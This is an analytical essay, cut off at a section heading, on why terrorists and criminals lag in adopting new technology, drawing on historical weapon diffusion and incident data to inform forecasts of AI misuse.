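# Why attackers are slow to adopt new technology, and what that means for forecasts of AI misuse

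## What the gap is and how it is measured

Terrorists, criminals and hostile hackers usually adopt a new technology later, and use it less, than they could. Scholars of terrorism and cybercrime study this gap to learn how attackers make decisions. It also matters for predicting how many attacks will involve artificial intelligence (AI), because forecasters have to estimate how far attackers will lag behind what AI systems can do, and for how long.

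Most terrorist attacks still rely on very old weapons, even though attackers have a huge supply of new technology within reach. In July 2026 Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian reported that guns and several types of bomb had accounted for over 80 percent of all terrorist attacks in the last decade. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They also counted 368,944 text-generating models that anyone could download on 26 May 2026 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The comparison is rough, because most of that decade passed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and counting attacks by weapon doesn't show whether the attackers asked a chatbot for help.

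### Terms

*Capability* is what a technology would let a skilled and willing attacker do. A capability is *available* to a type of attacker once such attackers can get it with the money, contacts and equipment they have. A model that a company keeps for its own staff may be highly capable but unavailable to criminals. *Adoption* is regular use in real attacks, not trials, boasts or training sessions. The *adoption lag* is the time between a capability becoming available to a type of attacker and those attackers adopting it, which excludes any time between invention and availability. The *attack rate* is the number of attacks of a given kind per year. *Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with AI than with the other means open to them, such as a search engine, a manual or an experienced friend.

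AI adoption and the attack rate can change independently. If fraudsters use a chatbot to write as many letters as they used to copy from a template, adoption is complete but the attack rate has not changed. The attack rate can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an 87 percent rise in one year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations, which typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. This rise was part of a wider growth in data theft, to which the report says AI contributed little and other factors probably contributed more.

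### From capability to harm

A capability hurts someone only if a whole chain of conditions holds:

1. The technology exists.
2. This type of attacker can get it.
3. Someone among them thinks of using it.
4. They choose it over the alternatives.
5. They carry out the attack.
6. The attack causes harm.

Progress can stall at any of these links. Some capabilities exist only in laboratories, and others reach an organisation but few of its members. *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) reports that leaders of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, let only mid-ranking commanders and their superiors use AI models because they do not trust their foot soldiers. A group can also have a tool and not know what to do with it. Boko Haram's fighters often seize weapons they do not recognise, and they used to wait for a contact in the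 wider jihadist network to explain them, but commanders now ask a chatbot.

Attackers who have considered a new technology may still prefer their existing tools. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of AI in the cybercrime underground, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) mention Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Researchers know the technique well, but ordinary criminals hardly use it. Older, simpler tools often cost less and already fit the criminals' business. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard laboratory demonstrations as a poor guide to adoption.

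Choosing a method does not guarantee a competent attack. CSIS points out that many terrorist plots fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot cannot remove those problems. An attack that goes ahead may also fail. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database run by the security writer Daniel Miessler, includes a failed attempt in April 2024 to deceive the password-manager company LastPass by faking its chief executive's voice.

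Harm requires every link in the chain, so forecasters can write the chain as a product of probabilities, and making one link easier achieves little while another remains blocked. Some obstacles also disappear faster than others. One training session can end a group's ignorance of a tool, while a settled preference for guns may outlast several generations of software. Two groups that are both five years behind may therefore need quite different forecasts.

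### The attackers

Terrorist groups such as Boko Haram and Somalia's al-Shabaab have members, money and sometimes territory. They can train people, but a failed experiment can expose the network or kill the experimenters. Lone attackers have no organisation to teach or restrain them. In January 2025, a lone attacker used a Tesla Cybertruck in a bombing in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense (2026), law enforcement described it as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device.

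Profit-driven criminals range from romance scammers to ransomware crews. Hughes and colleagues treat them as something like small technology start-ups, which face the same pressure as legal firms to earn money and save labour, plus the risk of being caught by the police. State-linked hackers work for a government or with its backing. They have salaries and research budgets, and Hughes and colleagues expect genuinely new methods to come mainly from places with such resources. A single adoption lag for "attackers" would average over all these groups and describe none of them well.

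### The S-shaped curve

When an innovation spreads widely, the number of adopters over time usually follows an S-shaped curve. It stays low at first, climbs steeply, then levels off. Imitation explains much of this shape. Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to learn from, and speeds up once there are many adopters to copy and many holdouts left to copy them. It levels off when the remaining holdouts have no use for the innovation or cannot get it.

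The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve. It sets the speed of adoption at *rA*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *A* is the number of adopters so far, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate while adopters are still few. Suppose 100 criminal gangs could use a tool, one already does, and the number of users at first roughly doubles each year. The curve gives about 7 gangs after three years, 24 after five, 56 after seven and 91 after ten. If the ceiling were 10 gangs instead, the curve would give 1.8 gangs rather than 2.0 after one year, and 3.1 rather than 3.9 after two. Nobody could tell the two curves apart at that stage with real crime data. A forecaster who has seen only the slow start therefore knows very little about the ceiling, and several flat years don't prove that adoption will never speed up.

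The steep part of the S-curve is not guaranteed either. For criminal technology, Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage curve from earlier work by Anderson and colleagues. Certain preconditions have to be in place, and the pioneers then have to overcome barriers to entry, such as the skill required. After that they look for ways to scale up, run into bottlenecks, and depend on defenders being absent or ineffective. Growth ends in saturation, when criminals compete for the same limited resources. Hughes and colleagues add that new ideas struggle in the underground because it has no outside investors, poor channels of information and a constant risk of arrest. Many experiments fail before they scale, and the S-curve describes only those that succeed, which take a long time to mature.

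### What the available measures count

Placing attackers on such a curve requires counting adopters. Because attackers don't answer surveys, researchers use indirect measures, each of which is closest to a different part of the chain.

| Measure | One unit of the count | Nearest part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed tools | A program that attackers could use or have used | Getting the technology |
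| Forum posts | A message in a criminal community | Thinking of it and choosing it |
| Banned accounts | A user whom an AI company caught | Preparing or carrying out an attack |
| Incident databases | An attack that somebody wrote up | Carrying out an attack |
| Police complaints | A victim who came forward | Harm |

*AI Hacking Incidents* is the most convenient data series on hacking and AI-assisted fraud. Up to 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks, of which 5 were from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. It also grades the evidence that AI was used. In 146 cases the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated, with evidence such as usage records, that the attacker used AI. In another 110 a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces like the style of the code, and in the remaining 33 AI use is only suspected. The site warns that its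 figures reflect what people noticed and published, which may differ from what happened.

That warning affects how to read the growth in the yearly total, which rose more than fivefold, then threefold, then a little over twofold with six weeks of 2026 still to run. An S-curve approaching its middle would look like this, but so might a slower rise in AI use combined with a fast rise in the number of people looking for it. A single disclosure can also distort the yearly totals. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 fall in February, and all five concern state-linked groups that OpenAI publicly identified that month as ChatGPT users. Also, 201 of the 289 cases rest on one independent publisher.

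Forum posts let researchers observe criminals before an attack and see the failures and complaints that never reach an incident report. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. The collection has limited coverage of people who keep their methods private, and Hughes and colleagues exclude organised crime groups and state hackers from their study.

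AI companies can observe how attackers use their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). The count omits attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who used another company's product. It also doesn't reliably show how many people were involved. Boko Haram's specialists, for example, hold accounts with several providers and switch when one blocks them, so one unit of fighters could appear as many accounts or none. Attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, have no account to ban.

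Counts of tools are better evidence of supply than of use. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) lists 154 open-source AI hacking tools, and a companion site to the incident database records which of them attackers have used. Such a list leaves out tools that criminals build and keep to themselves.

Complaints to the police are the most direct measure of harm, but they may also miss the most cases. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Victims may also not realize that AI was involved. In one study they cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time, and someone who believes a relative phoned is unlikely to report an AI fake. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking people directly. In a survey of over 16,000 people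 in ten countries, 2.2 percent, or roughly 350 respondents, said that somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. Bengio and colleagues found few such studies, and they list the lack of reliable statistics on the frequency and severity of harm from fake content as a key gap. Most of the evidence on this harm comes from incident databases.

### Attacks that nobody sees

For an AI-assisted attack to be recorded as one, someone has to notice the attack, recognise the part AI played, and publish that finding. Recognising AI's part is the step most likely to fail, because much of the help comes before the attack and leaves no trace at the scene. A bomb looks the same whether its maker learned from a manual or a chatbot. A database of plots and attacks from 2025, described in Small Wars Journal, shows attackers using AI to learn techniques, visualise the planned attack and refine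 their tactics. Investigators may learn of this later from a seized phone or a confession. After a bombing in Delhi in November 2025, reports that the main accused had consulted YouTube and ChatGPT were based on a charge sheet from May 2026, six months later.

Cyberattacks leave more digital traces, but it is still usually hard to tell whether AI played a part. Bengio and colleagues describe this as another evidence gap, since most of what is known about attackers' adoption of AI comes from incident reports and security firms' findings, which rarely allow confident attribution. A rise in attacks may come from AI or from something unrelated.

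The case of Boko Haram shows that attackers can adopt a technology without leaving much public evidence. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they described AI units in both main factions, training by foreign operatives from 2023 onwards, and the use of chatbots before, during and after operations. Until Juelich's study came out in July 2026, the prevailing view was that jihadists had taken up AI slowly and mostly for propaganda. Juelich attributes this view partly to the available data, because researchers can follow propaganda online but can't see a commander's questions to a chatbot about a captured weapon. Analysts had also inferred slow adoption from online supporters' arguments over whether AI was un-Islamic.

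This evidence is limited because it rests on the memories of 27 people who have left the group, and it does not measure uplift. Still, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, and the former members described AI use that had begun years earlier. Anyone who estimated the adoption lag from public sources in 2025 would have thought it had not yet ended, though for this group it probably had.

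An empty record is stronger evidence that nothing happened when an incident would probably have been reported. Suppose there are 20 AI-assisted attacks in a year, and investigators have a 5 percent chance of spotting and reporting AI's role in each. The chance that they report none is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If they had a 50 percent chance of reporting each one, the chance of no reports would be about one in a million. Hardly anyone would miss a mass-casualty attack, so the absence of reports is good evidence that no such attacks have happened. The absence of reported AI help in ordinary shootings and frauds is much weaker evidence that AI was not used. Gaps in the record can also close quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. By mid-November, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 25 attacks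 that AI had run on its own.

Reported cases can also overstate how far attackers have adopted a technology. Hughes and colleagues warn that a striking case may show only someone trying out a new tool that never does harm at scale. They add that security companies, which report many of these cases, have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

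## Why attackers keep to familiar weapons, and how new ones spread

Records of weapons are the best long-run evidence on how readily terrorists take up new technology, because investigators nearly always learn which weapon an attacker used but may never learn that a chatbot helped to plan the attack. These records show little change. Hoffman (2014), in *Low-Tech Terrorism*, points out that terrorists have relied on the gun and the bomb for more than a century. The Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich shot the governor of St Petersburg with a revolver in 1878, and Irish Fenians bombed London with dynamite a few years later. Guns now fire faster, and explosives are stronger and easier to hide, but terrorists have mostly not adopted the other weapons that armies have acquired since. Hoffman calls this operational conservatism and gives ease and cost as the obvious reasons for it. He also quotes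 the American terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1985 that terrorists "appear to be more imitative than innovative".

### How far guns and bombs dominate

Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, randomly sampled 5,000 attacks with a known weapon from a database of just over 22,000 terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2005. Explosives were used in 2,336 of the sampled attacks and firearms in 1,511. Since 45 attacks combined the two, about 76 percent involved at least one of them. Fire or firebombs were used in 550 attacks, and rockets, mortars and hand grenades in roughly 200 each. Chemical agents were used in 16 attacks and biological agents in two.

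CSIS's figure for the last decade, over 80 percent, is close to this. The two counts may classify grenades and rockets differently, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a rise. In the United States, guns alone account for more than half. The *T2V Weapon Brief* (2025) from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, found firearms in 57 percent of plots and attacks between January 2023 and July 2024, though its data also include attacks on schools and workplaces that arose from personal grudges.

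These shares are a coarse measure of how conservative attackers are. The "explosives" category ranges from a crude bomb in a public place to a massive vehicle bomb, so a group can improve its weapons a great deal without leaving the category. The database that Jackson and Frelinger used also covered only international attacks before 1998, so it misses most of the Provisional IRA's mortar attacks in Northern Ireland.

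Groups also varied widely around the average, as Jackson and Frelinger found when they looked separately at the fifty groups with the most attacks in their sample. Belgium's Communist Combatant Cells used explosives in all 15 of their recorded attacks, while Hezbollah and Fatah used more than half of the weapon types on the list. The average group used five types. Some groups kept many weapons, which gave them a suitable one for most opportunities but required constant practice to maintain their skills. Others concentrated on a few versatile weapons, and nearly all the groups with three or fewer types relied heavily on guns, explosives or both. A gun, for example, can be used in both kidnappings and assassinations. A specialized new weapon therefore has to displace one that already works well enough for most jobs, even if the new weapon is much better at its own.

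Dolnik (2006), in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns*, compared four groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Greece's November 17. He concluded that terrorists have mainly become better at using means they already had. He had to abandon military scholars' definition of innovation as the development of something new, because he could think of hardly any terrorist invention that met it. Rasmussen and Hafez (2010), in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, report a similar view from specialists who met in August 2010, including Dolnik and the political scientist Martha Crenshaw. They agreed that terrorists often innovate by gradually combining earlier methods. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, combined airline hijacking with suicide bombing, both of which terrorists had used for years.

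### Why a more powerful weapon can be the worse choice

Terrorists may keep to guns and bombs out of habit, or because they have weighed the alternatives. CSIS explains why a group might decide against a new weapon. A new type of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and time and embarrasses the group, and a mistake may lead the police to its members. Testing the weapon first would make failure less likely, but each test gives informers and surveillance another chance to detect the group. The possible gain is also smaller than the weapon's power suggests, because shootings and ordinary bombings already produce fear and news coverage.

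The criminologists Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) write in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* that a crime becomes more likely when *p* × benefits is greater than (1 − *p*) × costs, where *p* is the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. The same approach works for a choice between two weapons.

Suppose a group scores every outcome on one scale. A successful attack with its familiar weapon is worth 10 points and happens 80 percent of the time. A failure subtracts 5 points for lost members, cover and standing. The average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. A successful attack with a new weapon would be worth 30 points, but the group thinks it would work only 20 percent of the time, and the risk of discovery during testing subtracts another 3 points. The average is now 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −1, which is worse than doing nothing, even though a success would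 be worth three times as much. The group would score the new weapon above the familiar one only if it believed the new weapon would work more than about 43 percent of the time.

The group's estimate could double from 20 to 40 percent without changing its behaviour, but a small further rise would then make it switch. Steady improvement in a technology can therefore lead to sudden adoption. News of another group's success can also give the group the confidence it lacks, without any effort or spending of its own.

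A group that expected to last could accept early failures as part of learning, but many groups cannot expect to last. Austin Doctor and Sam Hunter, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2024, cite a review of earlier studies which found that about half of all terrorist organisations do not survive their first year.

The threshold in the example would fall from 43 to 23 percent if trying the new method took no time or money and failure did no harm. Asking a chatbot for help with a planned shooting comes close to this, since the attacker keeps the gun and loses only a few minutes if the answer is useless. The provider might notice, but that risk is smaller than the risk of testing a weapon. Attackers' conservatism about weapons is therefore a good reason to expect them to adopt unfamiliar AI-guided weapons slowly, but a poor reason to expect the same of AI in planning. CSIS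 likewise expects terrorists to take up AI as it becomes part of everyday software, because they usually adopt technologies that are already on sale, in wide use, or proven by states and companies.

Some evidence suggests that groups do weigh trade-offs in this way. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2019) used data on more than 350 terrorist organisations to study the choice between gun and bomb, which they expected to depend on a group's goals and size. Shooting is more dangerous for the attacker than bombing, so a campaign of shootings uses up members, and a group with few recruits can hardly sustain one. Guns are also more precise, and a group that wants to keep order among a population needs them. Both goals and size affected the choice, except among militias and groups with transnational goals.

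A group's goals and size predict which weapons it uses, so habit alone cannot explain the choice. But differences between groups do not prove that any one group changes its weapon when its circumstances change. A group might choose a sensible weapon when it is founded and then keep it out of habit.

### Two lists of attractive qualities

Two books try to identify the qualities attackers want in a weapon. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman applied to terrorism the methods planners use to make burglary or car theft harder. They summed up these qualities in the acronym MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a historian of security, gave her own list in *Power to the People* (2020), which Hammes (2020) reviews in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*. The two lists overlap a good deal.

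| What the attacker wants | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to get | Obtainable | Accessible, cheap |
| Easy to use | Uncomplicated | Simple to use |
| Easy to carry | Removable | Transportable |
| Easy to hide | Undetectable | Concealable |
| Does harm | Destructive | Effective |
| Has many uses | Multipurpose | Useful in many contexts, open to unexpected uses |
| On one list only | Reliable, safe, enjoyable | Symbolic, part of a cluster of technologies that strengthen one another |

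Neither list has had a proper test. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2019), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research that followed Clarke and Newman's book. They found much support for the general approach, but also gaps in data and method that prevent a full evaluation of MURDEROUS. ProtectUK, a British counterterrorism website, describes a study that applied EVIL DONE, Clarke and Newman's companion list for targets, to attacks in Great Britain. In that study, the last four qualities (destructible, occupied, near and easy) helped to explain which targets attract attackers, while the first four (exposed, vital, iconic and legitimate) were less useful. Some of the weapon qualities might likewise prove more useful than others.

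Cronin supports her theory with the histories of dynamite and the AK-47 rifle, two weapons that are famous because they spread. A harder test would include weapons that had the listed qualities but did not spread, or spread only after a long delay, as motor vehicles did. Vehicles have been cheap, common, simple and destructive for about a century, and they need no concealment. They would have scored highly on either list in 1925, yet terrorists made little use of them as ramming weapons until the 2010s. The lists may help to identify which technologies attackers could adopt, but not when attackers will adopt them.

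### Methods that nobody had thought of

One explanation for such delays is that people inclined to attack had not thought of the method. The anarchists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries bombed cafés and financial districts and were willing to kill bystanders. Trucks were already being mass-produced by the end of that period, but they kept using bombs.

Similarly, in 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, and returned the bottles to shops around Chicago. Seven people died. The crime required no new technology, because capsules had been sold unsealed on open shelves for decades, but hundreds of reports of tampering soon followed. Manufacturers then introduced protective seals, and Congress made tampering a federal crime.

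If attackers are slow to adopt a weapon because they don't know about it, a single news report can change that, and the lag may end without warning. But other explanations are possible, and they don't fit the two cases equally well.

Vehicle attacks were rarer before the 2010s, but they did happen. Palestinian attackers had used the method against Israelis, and in 2006 a man drove into a crowd of students at the University of North Carolina. After 2001, commentators openly wondered why terrorists did not use cars, and al-Qaeda's English-language magazine recommended the method in 2010. Few people acted on the idea, so knowing about it was evidently not enough to make attackers adopt it.

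Active promotion fits the timing better. In September 2014 a spokesman for Islamic State told supporters abroad to attack with whatever they had, including cars. The group had many sympathisers in Europe and readily claimed small attacks by people it had never met, whereas al-Qaeda had favoured large, symbolic operations. In July 2016 a truck driver killed 86 people in Nice, and similar attacks followed in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona within about a year. The Modern War Institute describes an attack in New York in October 2017, when a man inspired by Islamic State killed eight people with a rented pickup truck. That attack changed how American police assess the threat from vehicles.

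Tighter security probably also helped vehicle attacks spread. Closer surveillance and stricter controls on explosives make a bomb plot harder, so a vehicle looks better by comparison. This would also help explain why vehicle attacks were more common in Europe than in the United States, where guns are easier to buy. However, those controls tightened over many years, while vehicle attacks jumped in about two. Security can explain why attackers were open to a substitute, but promotion and the example of earlier attacks better explain why they chose vehicles at that time.

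Neither rival explanation fits the Tylenol case well, because no organisation promoted the method and no new security measure had closed off an alternative. Ignorance of the method is a more plausible explanation, with two reservations. First, shops, police and customers were looking for tampering after the poisonings, so some of the rise in reports may reflect vigilance, false alarms and hoaxes. Second, imitators learned both that the method existed and that it could panic a whole country, and they may have needed to learn only the latter.

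Hearing about an idea is enough for someone who lacked it, but will not persuade a doubter who needs to see it work. The history of attacks with airliners suggests that doubt is often the larger obstacle. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to hijack an airliner and crash it into the White House. The plane never took off, and no wave of imitators followed. In a bestselling 1994 novel, an airliner crashes into the US Capitol. The idea had thus been public for decades before the hijackers of 2001 carried it out.

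AI could shorten the first kind of delay more than the second. CSIS lists suggesting ideas as one way AI can help attackers plan, so a person who would never have thought of a method may now get it by asking. But reading a chatbot's prediction that the method would work is less persuasive than seeing a successful attack on the news.

### How a success spreads

Aircraft hijacking offers the best statistics on how attackers imitate one another. The New World Encyclopedia dates the first recorded case to February 1931, when armed revolutionaries seized a plane in Arequipa, Peru. Hijacking remained rare for more than three decades. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), Landes counted 19 hijackings and attempts outside the United States from 1961 to 1967, then 174 from 1968 to 1972.

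The criminologist Robert Holden, whose work Dugan and colleagues summarise, modelled how much each hijacking in the American part of this wave raised the rate of later ones between 1968 and 1972. A successful hijacking by someone who wanted transport, often to Cuba, led on average to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days. A successful hijacking for ransom led on average to two, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed hijackings in the United States had no such effect. Holden attributed 53 percent of all attempts for transport and 85 percent of those for ransom to imitation. In the best-known ransom case, in November 1971, a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000, parachuted from the plane and was never found. A rash of similar hijackings followed.

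By Holden's figures, 85 percent of ransom attempts were imitations, and each success inspired two more attempts while failures inspired none. Each attempt therefore led on average to 0.85 more, so a little over 40 percent must have succeeded. Had more than half succeeded, each attempt would have led to more than one other, and the wave would have grown until something else stopped it. Defenders can end a wave like this without stopping every attack if they keep the success rate below a threshold, which was one half for these hijackings.

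Dugan and colleagues then tested the idea on a longer record of 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003, with fuller information on the 828 before 1986. They modelled how the time to the next attempt varied with the attempts that came before it. New attempts became more frequent after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of failures. This supports imitation over a shared cause, such as political unrest, as the reason hijackings clustered, because a shared cause should have produced more attempts after failures too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a period of lax security could have produced both the successes and the further attempts.

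Hijackings became less common after American airports began to screen all passengers in 1973. The United States had 11 hijackings from 1973 to 1976, and Landes estimated that there would have been between 41 and 67 more without screening, even with the same risk of arrest. Dugan and colleagues, who studied a longer period, found that security measures reduced hijackings without a terrorist purpose but found no significant effect on terrorist ones. People who hijacked planes for money or transport seem to have given up more readily than people who did it for a cause.

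Rasmussen and Hafez trace the hijackings that the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) began in 1968 to earlier, non-political hijackings in Latin America. *How Terrorism Spreads* (Polo, 2020) argues more generally that when ethnic and religious groups choose terrorist tactics, they are influenced by similar groups in other countries.

### Suicide attacks and the cost of changing a routine

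Suicide attacks cost little money, but habit can delay their adoption. Horowitz argues in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) that the main barriers are organisational. Terrorist groups traditionally train their members to avoid capture and withstand interrogation, and a suicide attacker needs neither skill. A group that adopts the method has to change whom it recruits and how it prepares them, which threatens the standing of members who built their reputations on the old methods.

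The era of suicide attacks began in the early 1980s, and Hezbollah's 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut became a model. Horowitz compared groups that adopted the method with groups that did not. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt it, and the probability fell sharply with age. The most prominent older organisations, the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, all held back at first. In an earlier account, FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Horowitz compared them to successful companies that fail to adapt because they are stuck in their routines. Of these organisations, according to that account, only the PLO's largest faction, Fatah, ever adopted suicide attacks, almost two decades after they first appeared.

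Groups also learned new methods from one another. In the mid-1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences, to learn how to carry out a large suicide bombing. They brought back tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and written instructions do not convey, and al-Qaeda used it against two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. Hezbollah had also trained members of Hamas after Israel expelled them to Lebanon in 1992. Groups could also learn at a distance, as when reports of the explosive vests worn by Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers inspired Hamas to try something similar.

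Gilli and Gilli dispute this account in *The spread of military innovations*. In 2014, they reanalysed the spread of suicide attacks, corrected what they saw as flaws in Horowitz's research design, and found that the case no longer supported his theory. They argue that the explanation must include a group's incentive to overcome a technologically superior enemy.

The Palestinian groups help test both theories. Fatah and Hamas faced the same superior enemy, but Hamas began suicide attacks in the 1990s and Fatah did so only during the uprising that started in 2000. The enemy's superiority alone cannot explain that difference. Fatah's age and routines might, but so might politics, since the PLO spent most of the 1990s negotiating with Israel and had reason to avoid such attacks. The evidence that habit separately causes delay is therefore suggestive but still disputed.

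If Horowitz is right, how long attackers take to adopt AI depends partly on who they are. Established organisations would be slow to reorganise around it, but lone attackers and new groups have few routines to give up. Because so many groups collapse early and are replaced, caution among the survivors would do little to delay newcomers from adopting AI.

### Dynamite, and the dates compared

Dynamite spread faster than hijacking, partly because industry distributed it. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for blasting in mines and construction. In 1881 the revolutionary group People's Will used it to kill Tsar Alexander II of Russia, and anarchists carried out hundreds of bombings around the world in the following decades. According to Hammes, successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings with better tactics.

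The spread of dynamite bombings depended on the supply of explosives as well as on the example of earlier attacks. Of the 1,291 reported bombings that Cronin studied, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This pattern would be expected if availability limited adoption, but the factories also stood near mines, railways and industrial cities, where anarchists found many of their followers and targets. The effect of regulation is better evidence that supply mattered. According to Hammes, European countries that controlled explosives had fewer dynamite bombings, while in the United States, which did not control them, bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them.

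| Method | Means available | Early use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite bombing | 1867 | By 1881 | 1880s and 1890s |
| Aircraft hijacking | Early passenger flights, 1910s | 1931 | 1968 to 1972 |
| Modern suicide bombing | Cars and high explosives, by the 1920s | Early 1980s | 1990s and 2000s |
| Tampering with medicines | Decades before 1982 | 1982 | Late 1982 |
| Vehicle ramming | Mass-produced trucks, by the 1920s | Scattered cases before 2010 | 2014 to 2017 |

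Weapons have taken from under twenty years to about a century to come into wide use after they became available, so a first conspicuous success is a better starting point for a forecast than the date of invention. Imitators followed the Tylenol killer within weeks and the hijacker D. B. Cooper within months, and vehicle attacks multiplied in the year after the 2016 truck attack in Nice. The Peruvian hijackers of 1931 got only a flight to Lima for one of them after a ten-day stand-off, and hijacking stayed rare for decades.

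Everything in the table eventually spread, but other conspicuous attacks were not widely copied. No wave of nerve-gas attacks followed Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, although it made news around the world. Hoffman notes that the cult, despite its efforts, killed no more than 13 people, fewer than many ordinary bombings. Would-be imitators could see that the method was difficult and the results disappointing. A first AI-enabled attack should therefore raise a forecast most if it clearly outperforms the familiar method and other attackers could easily repeat it.

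### Whether pressure makes attackers innovate

Several researchers hold that attackers become more inventive under pressure, which would mean that they keep to familiar weapons mainly when they face little of it. The specialists at the 2010 workshop agreed that terrorists usually innovate to solve a problem, such as a new security measure or a failed strategy. The PFLP turned to hijacking after Arab armies had failed to defeat Israel. Hamas shifted heavily to mortars and rockets, and Jackson and Frelinger attribute this change to the barrier that Israel built to keep suicide bombers out.

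Doctor and Hunter argue that a severely constrained group has to accept the risks of innovation, even though an estimated 80 to 90 percent of creative ideas fail. Innovation may also mean adopting simpler technology, as in their main example. In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader reportedly told members to stop using mobile phones, which Israel could monitor, and to rely on older devices such as pagers. That September thousands of the pagers exploded almost simultaneously, injuring more than 2,500 people, in what was probably an Israeli operation.

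The workshop's evidence is biased because its organisers picked seven attacks for being innovative. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases how many groups came under similar pressure and carried on as before, or collapsed. The participants recognised part of the problem and recommended research on innovations that failed or did not spread. Dolnik, by contrast, found in his comparison that groups forced to adapt usually adjust their methods, attack a wider range of targets or attack more intensely, and do not necessarily turn to radically new technology. The strongest sign that a group would do so was a fascination with a particular weapon, or with innovation itself, that went beyond its practical value.

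Pressure seems to make attackers change weapons mainly when it blocks the old method altogether and a substitute already exists, as happened with Hamas. Otherwise a group can often change something other than its weapons. After September 2001 al-Qaeda could no longer easily send its militants abroad, so it recruited and trained people who already lived in Britain. In July 2005 they attacked London's transport system with home-made bombs. New security measures should raise forecasts of AI misuse most where they block a familiar method and attackers already have a working AI-based alternative to copy.

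## What skill still limits, and how far AI removes the limit

An attacker who has chosen a method still needs the skill to carry it out, and reading about it is often not enough. In *Beyond the Internet*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) argued that an online manual could not replace a training camp, contrary to the conventional wisdom at the time that terrorists could train themselves online. His reason was that the internet spreads *techne* (abstract technical knowledge) well but *mētis* (practical knowledge gained from experience) badly. *Mētis* includes knowing how to notice police surveillance, or what to do when a plan goes wrong halfway. It is close to tacit knowledge, the kind that al-Qaeda's operatives went to Hezbollah to learn.

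British plots partly fit this view. Two of the four men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005 had trained in Pakistan, and all four bombs exploded. In June 2007 a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither exploded, although the men were much better educated than the 2005 bombers. But a second group had tried to repeat the 2005 attack two weeks after it happened, and all of that group's bombs failed even though its leader had also gone to Pakistan for training. Training seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a bomb will work.

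Some attackers succeed without tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a working bomb. Written instructions were enough for him, though he also had patience, money and privacy. The bomb took months to build and killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. Later that day he killed 69 more on the island of Utøya, nearly all of them with guns, a more familiar weapon. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security if they count on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

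### Why weapons programmes stall with the instructions in hand

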